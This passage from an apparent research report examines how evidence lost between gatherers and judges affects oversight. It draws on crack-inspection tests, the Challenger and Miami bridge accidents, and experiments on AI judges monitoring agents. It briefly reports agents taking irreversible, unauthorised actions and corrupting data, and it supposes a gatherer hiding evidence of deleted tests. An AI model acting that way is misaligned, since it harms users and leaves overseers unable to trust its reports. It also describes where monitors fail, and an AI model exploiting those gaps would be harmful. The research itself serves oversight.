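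In Phase III, each team filmed a standard test pattern of fine lines. One analyst identified the smallest lines he could distinguish in the live picture and then in the recording. There was no significant difference. But the pattern was printed on clear glass, so the test could not show how compression affects a faint crack on a textured surface. It also depended on one person's judgement, and he knew which picture he was looking at.

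Recordings of the steel plates showed no clear loss of quality in any of the three phases, so poor recordings are unlikely to be the main reason secondaries missed cracks in Phase III. Recordings of ceramic did lose quality, and the same could happen in other inspections because compression can vary with the surface and the software settings.

### Comparing a camera with an inspector on site

Everyone in NRC's study, including the primary analysts, worked through a camera. The study can therefore show how much a second analyst adds to a remote inspection, but not whether an inspector who could see and touch the metal directly would have found more cracks. The conditions were also easier than in a reactor. The plates were flat and clean, a motorised mount held the camera steady, and the tests excluded murky water, surface deposits, radiation damage to the camera and hard-to-reach places. NRC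 suggests that inspectors in the field might do worse.

A fair comparison would use the same planted defects in three conditions: inspectors on site, inspectors who control a camera, and engineers at a desk who have only someone else's recording. Comparing the first two would show what is lost by working through a camera, and comparing the last two would show what is lost by being unable to choose the view. Unlike NRC's secondaries, the desk engineers would have to work without the first inspector's list, because otherwise their results would depend partly on what that inspector had found. The test would also need to measure detection and false-alarm rates in each condition.

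On-site inspection is also an imperfect standard, because inspectors rate the same structure differently. In a study published by the US Federal Highway Administration in 2001, 49 bridge inspectors examined the same structures. *Automated Gaze-based Behavioral Segmentation and Temporal Representation for Bridge Inspection* (Jimenez Gil, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's result that only 68% of ratings for the main parts of a bridge fall within one point of the average, and 95% within two. On the American scale of 0 to 9, if the average rating for a bridge deck were 5 ("fair"), ratings within two points would range from 3 ("serious") to 7 ("good").

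As with radiologists, a remote engineer's disagreement with an on-site inspector is evidence of lost information only if it exceeds this ordinary spread. The 2001 study also found gaps in the inspectors' notes and photographs. An engineer who later judges the bridge from the file would therefore have an uncertain rating and too little evidence to check it.

A camera also cannot record some defects, such as the hollow areas in concrete that inspectors find by tapping. Flotzinger, Rösch and Braml (2023), in *dacl10k*, assembled 9,920 photographs from real bridge inspections to train software that recognises damage. They could label hollow areas only because inspectors on site had already outlined them in chalk. A drone could photograph the chalk but could not have found the hollow areas from pictures, so more photographs or a better camera would not remove this capture loss.

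Even visible damage can be too fine to measure in an ordinary photograph. Flotzinger and colleagues note that German inspectors must document cracks as narrow as 0.2 millimetres. The average photograph in their collection is 1,950 pixels wide, so if it showed two metres of concrete, each pixel would cover about one millimetre, five times the width of such a crack. The crack might still appear as a faint line, but nobody could measure its width from the picture. The team also rejected nearly 30% of about 7,000 photographs because they were blurred or overexposed, or showed faces or number plates. Since this figure includes photographs rejected for privacy, it does not show how many inspection photographs are unusable.

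### Defects that inspectors saw but did not photograph

Jimenez Gil's team had eight graduate students in structural engineering fly a simulated drone around a virtual concrete bridge with 24 planted defects. The students had 15 minutes to photograph as many defects as they could. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, so the team could measure a loss that the photographs alone would not reveal, namely the defects that a student had looked at but not documented.

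| | Average number of defects | Share of the 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted on the bridge | 24 | 100% |
| Looked at | 20.4 | 85% |
| Photographed | 16.9 | 70% |

On average, the students never looked at about 3.6 of the defects and looked at another 3.5 without photographing them. An engineer who received only the photographs would therefore miss 30% of the defects, even if they found every defect the photographs showed.

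Jimenez Gil and colleagues point out that a student might look straight at damage without recognising it, or recognise it but not photograph it. The first omission is a misreading by the gatherer and the second is closer to ordinary selection loss, but the judge receives the same incomplete set of photographs in both cases. None of the students photographed the hairline cracks on one column, while all of them found the more obvious places where concrete had broken away or water had eroded it.

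The way a gatherer searches may affect how much they document. One student who often returned to parts of the bridge photographed 18 defects, while another who went back less often photographed 13. The first also scored higher on a test of spatial ability, which may explain the difference instead. Students who spent more of their time scanning the whole bridge tended to photograph fewer defects. But the researchers compared 16 measures of behaviour with nine measures of performance, which gives 144 pairs for only eight people, so some strong correlations would probably arise by chance. The researchers treat the correlations only as ideas for larger studies.

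The students were not licensed inspectors, and because the bridge was simulated, the experiment couldn't test what someone on site would have found. The 70% is therefore not an estimate for professional drone inspections. The experiment does show why a reader can't tell from the number of defects in a file how many the gatherer encountered.

Sending the complete drone video would let the judge look for defects that the gatherer saw but did not photograph. This may help less than expected, since NRC's secondaries had complete recordings and still did not increase the number of cracks found. The judge might do better if the gatherer also had to film every part of the structure closely, from more than one angle, whether or not it looked damaged. The recording would then depend less on what the gatherer had noticed, although someone would still have to search it.

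## Accidents in which engineers judged from what others sent

Tests with planted cracks leave out deadlines, customers and chains of command. Accident investigators encounter all three, and can often trace who held a piece of evidence and how far it got by obtaining the charts, emails and minutes that people worked from. Engineers relied on what others sent them before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 and before a new footbridge fell onto a Miami road in 2018. The third case is a fractured girder above the Mississippi River. An old video had captured the damage, but nobody had acted on it.

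### The call before the Challenger launch

*Challenger* broke apart shortly after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued the night before that the weather was too cold to launch. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs that night from charts, faxes and testimony.

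Thiokol's engineers were in Utah, and the NASA booster managers they had to convince were in Alabama and Florida. They spoke by telephone for nearly two hours, using about 14 charts that Thiokol had faxed. The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, had inspected the boosters from the coldest launch so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), and had found jet-black grease where gas had leaked past the first ring. The forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

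Someone on the line objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, but he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber behaved and still didn't have it, which was a capture loss. He did have photographs of the damage, but the people at the other sites could only hear him. When he last tried to persuade Thiokol's managers with the photographs, the company had muted the line for a private discussion.

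The best available evidence was a simple comparison that nobody had made, between the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage and those of flights without it. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers looked only at the flights with damage, meaning erosion, leakage or overheating. There were seven, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. A pattern appears when the flights without damage are included.

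| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff for "coldest" was chosen from the results. The objection about the 75°F flight fails because the table shows that damage could occur in warm weather but usually didn't.

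Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, reanalysed the full record in 1989 and found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The 13% estimate is uncertain because it relies on extending the trend 22°F below the coldest previous flight. The University of Waterloo has used the introduction to their paper to teach students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

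Leaving out the undamaged flights was an unusual selection loss because NASA had its own records of those flights. The judges could have asked for a comparison of damaged and undamaged flights or made it themselves. The Commission found that neither organisation had ever made this comparison. Two-way conversation with the gatherer didn't help because nobody noticed that the undamaged flights were missing.

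### What senior officials never heard

Thiokol left the call for half an hour and came back with the opposite recommendation. Joseph Kilminster, a vice-president, read out the reasons for launching and later faxed them to NASA. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly, who still opposed the launch, testified that his managers had made the decision without polling the engineers. Even Thiokol's representative in Florida, Allan McDonald, told the Rogers Commission that he did not know what other data his colleagues in Utah had considered.

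NASA's booster managers judged the evidence during the call, but they were also gatherers for the officials above them. At about 11.30 that night, their project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, telephoned the head of the shuttle programme about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the O-rings, which he considered settled and a matter for his own level. The programme head, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, had heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and then resolved it. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the launch.

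"Thiokol recommends launch" accurately summarized the company's final position but left out a serious dispute. An AI judge would face the same problem, compression loss, if it received only the agreed verdict of several agents. It would also need to know who had disagreed and what, if anything, had changed their minds.

The same kind of loss had occurred a year earlier. After the 53°F flight, an 18-page briefing warned that low temperatures made leaks more likely. By the time it reached the top level of NASA's launch reviews, it had been cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature. Five days before the *Challenger* launch, staff wrongly marked the O-ring problem as closed in a tracking system, so reviewers did not receive the usual reminder about it.

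On the morning of the launch, a crew checking for ice measured about 25°F on the left-hand booster and 8°F near the lower end of the right-hand one. They didn't report the readings because the launch rules set no limit for surface temperature. The readings might have prompted someone to ask again whether the O-rings were too cold, even though they didn't measure the temperature of the O-rings themselves.

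### Missing data or pressure

The Commission's findings support two explanations of the decision to launch. It said that the people who approved it did not know the history of the O-rings or the engineers' objections, and would probably have waited if they had known. But it also found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

There is plenty of testimony about pressure on Thiokol. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said that Thiokol's first recommendation appalled him. Mulloy asked, in roughly these words, whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch, though he said that reports had taken the remark out of context. During the private discussion, a Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to put on his management hat. Lund later said that the company was used to proving its boosters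 were ready, but that night it had felt it had to prove they would fail.

Others disagreed. Jerald Mason, the executive who made the remark about the hat, said that NASA's reaction had made little difference to him. He recalled that the discussion had depended on tests in which O-rings still sealed after engineers had cut pieces out of them. Mulloy said that Thiokol itself had asked for the break, and Hardy described the call as similar to many earlier ones. All three men had reason to defend their conduct, as did the engineers who had opposed the launch.

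Missing data cannot fully explain the actions of NASA's booster managers, because they heard the correct recommendation, with reasons, before Thiokol withdrew it. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the centre that managed the boosters, summarises the Commission's view that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. However, the engineers' evidence was enough to justify waiting only if NASA had to prove that the launch was safe. It was not enough to prove that the launch was dangerous, so the missing comparison with undamaged flights would have mattered most once the burden of proof had shifted to the engineers.

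The officials above the managers never heard about the dispute, so lost information explains their decision much better than pressure does. Pressure may have influenced what the managers passed on, but if a rule had required them to report any initial recommendation against launching, the officials would still have heard about it.

### Photographs of a cracking footbridge

The Florida International University footbridge was to cross an eight-lane road in Miami. Builders cast its 53-metre concrete main span beside the road and moved it into place on 10 March 2018. It collapsed five days later, killing six people and injuring ten. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), reproduces many of the emails about the cracks that appeared before the collapse.

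FIGG Bridge Engineers had designed the bridge, MCM was building it, and Bolton, Perez was inspecting the construction. The cracks were at the north end, where a sloping concrete member met the deck. MCM and Bolton, Perez photographed them and sent the pictures to FIGG, whose lead engineer had to judge whether the cracks were dangerous.

Some information was lost or delayed on the way. On 24 February, workers heard a loud crack and found damage at the joint. Bolton, Perez reported it four days later but labelled the photographs with the wrong locations. FIGG asked for a clearer report on 7 March, although it had already worked out where the main crack probably was and expected MCM just to seal it. On 12 March, MCM emailed 16 photographs, described some of the cracks as "rather large" and asked for an immediate response. Only two showed the joint that later failed. FIGG later said the discussion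 was about the neighbouring block of concrete under the deck.

But the packet contained enough to cause alarm. Engineers often accept cracks up to about 0.4 millimetres wide in reinforced concrete, and these cracks were more than 40 times as wide. MCM had also told FIGG that the cracking had worsened after workers loosened the steel rods in the sloping member. In an internal email, FIGG staff wrote that the cracks "grew slightly", but NTSB investigators who studied the emailed photographs thought the damage had increased significantly. On 13 March, FIGG told MCM twice that the cracks were not a safety issue.

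At about eight o'clock on the morning of the collapse, FIGG's lead engineer went onto the bridge and looked at the cracks himself. According to the Bolton, Perez minutes of a meeting an hour later, he said that they looked more significant in person than in the photographs. FIGG's own minutes omit this remark. So the photographs had probably understated the damage, but seeing it directly did not change his verdict, and FIGG again said at the meeting that there was no safety concern.

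An engineer who had not already given an opinion might have reacted differently to the same view. The lead engineer had spent two days defending his judgement, and he was judging whether his own firm's design was failing. Evidence may have less effect when it arrives after a judgement, as it did in the experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, so a site visit after the verdict is a weak test of whether better evidence would have changed the verdict had it come earlier.

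FIGG decided to tighten the rods again, reasoning that this would return the bridge to its earlier, less cracked condition. But cracked concrete does not return to its earlier state, and because the member sloped, tightening the rods pushed the joint sideways with about 1.6 times the force that clamped it down. The bridge fell just after workers had finished. A Bolton, Perez employee had been watching the cracks and had not seen them grow. The firm had heard about the plan only that morning, too late to bring in its specialist inspector for this kind of work.

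### How much the design error explains

The NTSB names FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause of the collapse. In the final design, the sliding force on the joint was 978,000 pounds and the joint's capacity was 1,369,000 pounds, so the joint seemed strong enough. But another of FIGG's models, which represented the finished bridge, gave a force of 1,990,000 pounds, and federal engineers later calculated a capacity of only 1,130,000 pounds. (All four figures include the safety factors that the design rules require.) The joint was too weak as designed, which better photographs could not have changed.

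An outside review should have caught the error before construction. FIGG hired another firm, Louis Berger, which cut its price from $110,000 to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven. The contract still covered the joints, but the firm did not analyse them, and later said it had too little money and time to do so. It nevertheless signed the certificates Florida required to confirm that the design complied with the rules. Florida's transport department received these certificates, and anyone who relied on them would have assumed that the firm had checked the whole design. The firm itself had access to the plans, so its failure to analyse the joints was not a loss between gatherer and judge.

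The bridge failed because of the design error, but traffic was still passing underneath even though all the main parties knew about the cracks and several had the power to help close the road. The NTSB treats their failure to do so as one reason the collapse was so deadly, and the lead engineer's misjudgement of the cracks as a contributing cause. In a separate statement, its vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested that every organisation had relied on that engineer's assurance. Sending the same packet, including the photographs, to an independent engineer with the authority to close the road might have saved lives.

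### A fracture in the background of a video

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries a six-lane highway across the Mississippi between Arkansas and Tennessee. Inspectors closed it on 11 May 2021 after finding a partial fracture in one of the main steel members supporting an arched span, according to *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (2021), a report by the engineering firm Wiss, Janney, Elstner (WJE). The bridge did not collapse, but it stayed closed until August.

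Three days after the closure, the Arkansas Department of Transportation confirmed that a drone video from May 2019 showed damage in the same place. According to ARDOT (2021), a contractor had filmed it while inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge, not the steel below. Later inquiries found that the fracture was visible in images from as early as 2016 and that inspectors had failed to report it in several annual inspections, according to ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication*.

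The video showed the damage, so this was not capture, selection or compression loss. The contractor's task was to inspect other parts of the bridge, and somebody looking for worn cables could easily overlook a girder in the background. Radiologists in an experiment described earlier similarly failed to mention unusual neck arteries until somebody asked about them.

There had been a capture loss much earlier. Arkansas Business reports that the fracture in the weld was not visible to ordinary inspection at first, and that an ultrasonic examination in 1982 missed it. By 2016, the crack was visible, and an inspector could have found it by looking.

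The department had an inspector who visited the bridge, so it did not depend on the drone. He was responsible for that part of the bridge in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, according to Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*. The department dismissed him, saying he had not followed the required procedure. He said safety concerns about the inspection equipment had prevented him from spotting the fracture, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*. WREG, a Memphis television station, reported that the department's internal report also criticised managers for failing to act and described a culture in which team members could not question their leaders.

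Dividing the work played a smaller part here. The inspector reported no problems with the girders in 2019 and 2020. An engineer reading those reports at a desk could not tell whether the inspector had examined a girder closely and found it sound or had not examined it properly. A record of which surfaces he had looked at, and from what distance, would have shown the difference. A log of the pages an AI gatherer opened would do the same, although the gatherer could open a page and miss what was on it.

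This case also gives a reason to divide the work more. A second person who checked the girders in the 2019 video might have found the fracture two years earlier, without visiting the bridge.

### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

An accident report can establish that a particular kind of information loss happens in practice, and sometimes how. The *Challenger* testimony shows that a company's internal dispute can disappear within a few hours, even when the people on both sides are experienced and can question each other directly. The testimony can't show how often this happens, or whether remote judges make such mistakes more often than engineers on the spot. Measuring detection and false-alarm rates requires studies with known faults, such as the NRC's tests with cracked plates.

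One difficulty is hindsight. Investigators know which joint failed, so they can pick out the relevant chart from several inches of launch paperwork. Construction Equipment Guide reports that after the Mississippi bridge closed, a drone hobbyist searched his archive and found that he, too, had a 2019 image of the damage. By then he knew where to look. Hindsight also affects the NTSB's reading of how the cracks in the emailed photographs grew. Its criticism of their width is more secure, because engineers had a standard for acceptable cracks before the collapse.

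Hindsight also affects what witnesses say they would have done. Lucas and the launch director said that better information would have led them to oppose or stop the launch, but they were speaking after seven people had died. Even a perfect analysis that morning might have given them a risk of something like the statisticians' 13%. That was far too high, but the launch would still have looked likely to succeed.

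Another difficulty is that investigators study bad outcomes. They don't hold hearings when an engineer correctly judges a bridge from photographs, or when a manager omits a warning and the flight lands safely. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the *Challenger* accident, and seven of those flights returned safely with damaged O-rings. Counting only accidents in which information was lost would repeat the mistake that Thiokol and NASA made when they compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. To find out whether dividing the work makes errors more likely, researchers would also need the decisions that turned out well, including those that engineers made from incomplete information.

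## Experiments that change what an AI judge is shown

Researchers can test how the evidence packet affects an AI judge by giving the same model the same case twice, in separate sessions, and changing only the packet. Unlike a radiologist rereading a scan, the model can't remember its first reading. If people have already labelled the cases, researchers can compare the judge's detection and false-alarm rates with each packet. Any difference comes from the packet, apart from random variation between runs.

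Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran experiments on seven public datasets, which include answers to questions, news summaries and translations. A "blind" judge worked with a context loss, receiving only the AI-written text and sometimes the question. An "informed" judge also received the source material that the text was supposed to be consistent with, such as the article behind a summary.

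In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The blind judge passed the answer in all three attempts, and the informed judge flagged it.

### What the source material adds

The cleanest comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three models judged the claims with and without the document. They were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Without the document, the most expensive model did barely better than the cheapest, though it cost 10 to 17 times as much.

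For the cheapest model, the document cut the false-alarm rate from 43% to 15%, which implies that the detection rate rose from about 58% to 74%. All three models are much weaker than the best now available. A newer judge might already have more of the facts, but it would still lack any that appear only in a document it wasn't given.

Showing the judge the source material doesn't always raise the detection rate. In an experiment on 632 sentences from news summaries, seeing the source article mainly stopped the judge from objecting to correct sentences. The experiment also tested replacing the article with a correct, human-written summary of it.

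| What the judge saw besides the AI's summary | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary did not help the judge by itself, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treats the reference as the only acceptable summary, so it calls a true detail in the AI's summary unsupported if the reference leaves it out. The judge may also rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article. The small difference between 0.552 and 0.565 could be chance, but the larger drop from adding the reference to the article appeared in all three runs.

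When questions had a single correct answer, showing the judge that answer helped more than showing it the background facts. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the answer, 0.852 with the facts and 0.645 with neither. An AI agent's work is usually more like a summary, which has no single correct version. There are many honest ways to repair a program, for example, so showing the judge one good repair might lead it to flag other good ones.

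Giving the judge another item's source document did more harm than giving it no document. The detection rate rose from 61% to 76%, but false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge was objecting to more of the text, and some of those objections happened to fall on real errors.

### Which parts of the packet matter

To separate the effects of different kinds of evidence, the team judged 166 answers in 16 set-ups. The set-ups varied whether the judge was shown the question, the source passages, and a list of what counts as an error, and whether the judge was a language model or a simpler program. The team then averaged the effect of each of these four choices over every possible order of adding them.

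Among the set-ups with a language model, the source passages accounted for the whole gain in detection rate, 32.2 percentage points. The list of errors reduced false alarms the most, by about 3.6 per error-free answer. Showing the question did not improve detection or reduce false alarms.

The 0.322 should be treated with some caution because it comes from an analysis the team chose after seeing the results, not the test they had committed to. They had predicted that the source would matter most among all four choices, but the choice of judge accounted for a gain of 0.181 and the source for only 0.105. Leaving the simpler program out of the analysis is reasonable because, without a source, it calls every claim unsupported, so it detects every error but raises more than nine false alarms per error-free answer.

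The gain also depends on how researchers match the judge's complaints to the errors people marked. Here, another language model decided whether a complaint identified the error. With this method, detection rates on a larger set of 400 answers were 65% without the source and 91% with it. When a match instead requires the text the judge quotes to overlap the marked error, the rates are 95% and 92%, so the gain disappears. Without the source, the judge does well under that rule because it quotes so much of the answer that it usually includes the error. The result for the 1,100 claims avoids this problem because the judge only had to say whether each claim was supported.

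A small part of the source was almost as useful as the whole. The team selected the three sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. With only these sentences, the judge detected 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, although the team had predicted no increase. With only the other 89% of the source, the judge still detected 87% of the errors, but false alarms nearly tripled, so selection loss in this experiment mostly made sound claims look unsupported.

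This is encouraging for anyone who wants to send a judge excerpts, but the task was easier than many in oversight because the gatherer could use each answer's claims to decide what to look for. A gatherer could use an agent's final report the same way if the question is whether the report is true, but would have no such claims to work from when searching 500 pages for any kind of misconduct.

Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the detection rate by only five points. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and barely affected detection.

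### The predictions that failed

The team wrote down 83 predictions, nearly all before the experiments they concerned, and tested 81 of them. Fifty of the results went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the threshold set in advance. The team, which works for the company Hosho, kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify when they were written. The team also discloses that it wrote two of them, both about the reference summary, after seeing some of the relevant results.

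Showing a judge the original sentence lowered its detection rate for translation errors by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian, although the team had expected it to help. They suggest that the sentence drew the judge's attention to the meaning and away from other errors. Removing the question raised a blind judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790, although they had expected it to fall. The question may have prompted the judge to guess an answer and then flag anything different, but the wording of the instructions also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

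The theory of information loss predicted individual results poorly. The team estimated, in bits, how much information the source carried about each answer, and expected the judge to improve most where the estimate was highest. The correlation was almost zero. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits how well an ideal judge can do but doesn't predict how much a real one will gain. The estimate was also crude, because about 60% of the questions received the maximum possible value.

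### Acting on a blind judge's reports

False alarms do more damage when a system acts on them automatically. In another experiment, models revised their own responses after reading a judge's report, and a program checked whether the revisions followed the user's instructions. The original responses met 84% of the requirements. The revisions met 70% when the judge was blind, meaning it had seen only the response, and 88% when the judge was informed. They met 87% when the model was simply told to revise. The blind judge's reports led the models to meet 90 requirements they had missed and break 331 they had met.

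That judge had seen none of the instructions, which would be unusual in practice, so the team also tried a judge that saw the user's request with the detailed requirements removed, as if they were in a separate policy document. Its reports still lowered the share by eight percentage points, so for this task, providing no report would have been better than providing one from a judge that did not know the rules.

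### Packets without the action under judgement

In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether seeing the rest of an agent's run helps a judge assess one step. They discovered that their software had been withholding evidence by accident, whereas Kumar's team had done so deliberately. A program called a renderer, which converted the recorded runs into text packets, copied the agent's messages but omitted its tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to search a database or change an order. Many steps consisted only of tool calls, so 53 of the 60 steps being judged were blank.

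The 60 steps came from 30 runs, with one faulty step and one correct step from each. A partial packet ended at the step being judged, and a full packet continued to the end of the run. The team restored the missing calls and used five judges to compare the packets with and without them. Each judge read every packet twice, and a step counted as flagged only if the judge called it faulty both times. The table gives the number of steps flagged out of 30, before and after the team restored the calls.

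| Judge | Faulty steps, partial packet | Correct steps, partial packet | Faulty steps, full packet | Correct steps, full packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 | 17 → 22 | 2 → 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 | 13 → 18 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 | 12 → 21 | 8 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 9 → 15 | 4 → 3 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 | 18 → 16 | 15 → 4 |

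With the partial packets, Opus 5 answered "cannot decide" at least once for every blank step. The other judges sometimes did the same, but often flagged steps they couldn't see. With most of the faulty steps blank, Luna flagged 22 of the 30 faulty steps and 23 of the 30 correct ones. With all the calls included, it flagged 20 faulty steps and seven correct ones. A test on faulty steps alone would not have shown the harm from the missing calls. The judges differed in their instructions and settings as well as their models, so the table is not a fair ranking of the models.

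An overseer cannot tell from an abstention or a flag which call is missing. A judge may abstain because the packet is incomplete or because the evidence is ambiguous, and it was not given the option to answer "this packet is defective". It may flag a step because it saw a bad action or because the step was empty. Even when a flag on a blank step matches the label, the judge has not detected the error, because it never saw the action.

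The omission also nearly led to the false conclusion that seeing later events in the run helped Opus 5 a great deal, when most of the apparent benefit came from the missing calls. With the original packets, Opus 5 flagged 15 more faulty steps and only two more correct ones when it could see the rest of the run. With the calls restored, seeing the rest of the run added just two flags on faulty steps and none on correct ones.

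### Checking the packet against the record

The defective packets had passed the existing checks. Each matched its *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the code was calculated, so a packet that was incomplete from the start still matches.

Two separately written programs also checked the records and packets against ten requirements, and both found no violations. When Xia and colleagues planted faults, they found that both programs checked that every tool call had a result, but not that every result had a call. The programmers had worked from the same plan, so the second program gave less protection than it seemed to.

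The team proposes four tests, none of which needs an AI judge:

1. Build a packet from a step whose action appears only in a tool call, and compare the action, its details and its position with the original record.
2. Break each requirement on purpose and see whether the checking program objects.
3. Make a check fail, and confirm that no packet from the failed run reaches the judge.
4. Change a packet after its last check, and confirm that the judge's software refuses to read it.

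The team then added controls to the pipeline and tested them against 19 planted faults. The controls stopped 18 before a stand-in for the judge read any packet, and the remaining fault was in an old script that never ran. The result is promising, but the team developed the controls on the same 30 runs, wrote the faults with knowledge of the code, and has not yet tested the method on other pipelines.

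Packet validation works best when someone can state in advance what every packet must contain. A checker can easily confirm that a packet includes every tool call, but to confirm that it includes every page that bears on honesty, the checker would have to make much of the judgement itself. If a gatherer chose ten accurate excerpts and left out the page with the deleted tests, the packet could still pass all four validation tests. A rule requiring the packet to list every deleted file would catch that omission, but someone would have to think of the rule beforehand. Comparing the packet with the record also cannot recover anything that the record never captured.

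### Having the evidence and using it

An AI judge can reach the wrong verdict even when it is shown the full transcript. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 300 tasks for AI agents, 86 of which forbid particular actions, such as emailing someone the user has not authorised. A program checks the agent's tool calls and the services' own logs for violations of these rules. *Claw-Eval* also tested whether an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could find the same violations. The judge received the full transcript, including every tool call, and the grading program's code. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program had found, or 44%.

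Adding the complete service logs didn't change which of those 12 the judge missed. With the logs, it raised two false alarms in 50 clean cases, up from none, though that increase could be chance. On a larger set of runs from 14 models, the judge without the logs missed 37 of 96 violations.

Two people then reviewed the 12 disputed cases without knowing which method had flagged them, and they agreed with the program every time. In these cases, agents took irreversible actions without confirmation, guessed when an instruction was ambiguous, made unauthorised transactions or corrupted data that later steps relied on. The reviewers could recognise the violations from the evidence, so the judge misread the evidence rather than lacking information. Im's judge similarly passed most of the forbidden database changes even when it had the full transcripts.

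This evidence against giving judges more access is weaker than it may seem, because the logs may have added little new information. The transcript already contained every tool call, and the program finds safety violations mainly from the details of those calls. Kumar's blind judges, by contrast, lacked material that settled the question. More access helps when the judge's material lacks the decisive fact, but if the fact is already there, the judge needs a better way to find it or apply the rule.

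The program is also an incomplete reference standard. The 27 cases are the violations it found, so the comparison can't show how many it missed. The reviewers disagreed with the verdict on two of 50 other cases that both methods had passed. A fixed rule can detect an email sent to an unauthorised address, but not one that misleads an authorised reader. Ye and colleagues therefore use the program wherever they can write a rule and leave the remaining questions to an AI judge.

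Another experiment, in *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), found that a judge did better when it extracted the evidence before reaching a verdict. The judge had to decide whether an agent that browsed websites to answer a question had seen evidence for its answer. When the judge first wrote down what each screenshot showed and then judged from those notes, it agreed with people on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on their length. When it judged directly from the screenshots, it agreed on 58% to 72%.

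The screenshots did not fairly represent the full source, though, because the judge saw them either at reduced resolution or in groups of eight. The comparison also measured agreement, so it doesn't show whether the notes reduced missed faults or false alarms. Nam and colleagues had in effect divided gathering from judging within a single model, and the notes also lost information. In one case, a product photograph supported the agent's answer, but the judge had not recorded the relevant details, so it could not verify the answer later.

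### Judges that fetch their own evidence

A judge with tools can look for evidence beyond the packet it receives. You et al. describe judges with varying freedom to do this. Some follow a fixed procedure, such as running the code in every programming case. Others search only when the evidence looks weak, or choose each check based on the previous result. The most active judges create new evidence, for example by operating an application to see whether it works. These judges can reduce follow-up loss and sometimes capture loss, because they can examine a file or database that the transcript does not show.

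The measured gains are uneven. The survey compares five judges that carry out separate checks with three that only reason about the text they are given. On each benchmark, the judge picks the better of two answers. TIR-Judge, which can write and run code, is the strongest of the five.

| Benchmark | TIR-Judge | Four other judges with checks | Three judges that only reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 52.0–87.6% | 80.1–86.0% |
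| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 50.2–66.9% | 70.4–73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 44.8–51.9% | 64.6–67.7% |

We can learn little from these results about how well a judge can find missing evidence. The benchmarks supply two finished answers, which often already contain the evidence needed to decide between them. The judges also use different models with different training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. All the models are small, at about seven or eight billion parameters, and a more capable one might use its tools better. The AgentHorizon result mentioned earlier is a closer comparison, in which one model scored about seven points lower when it inspected the record through tools.

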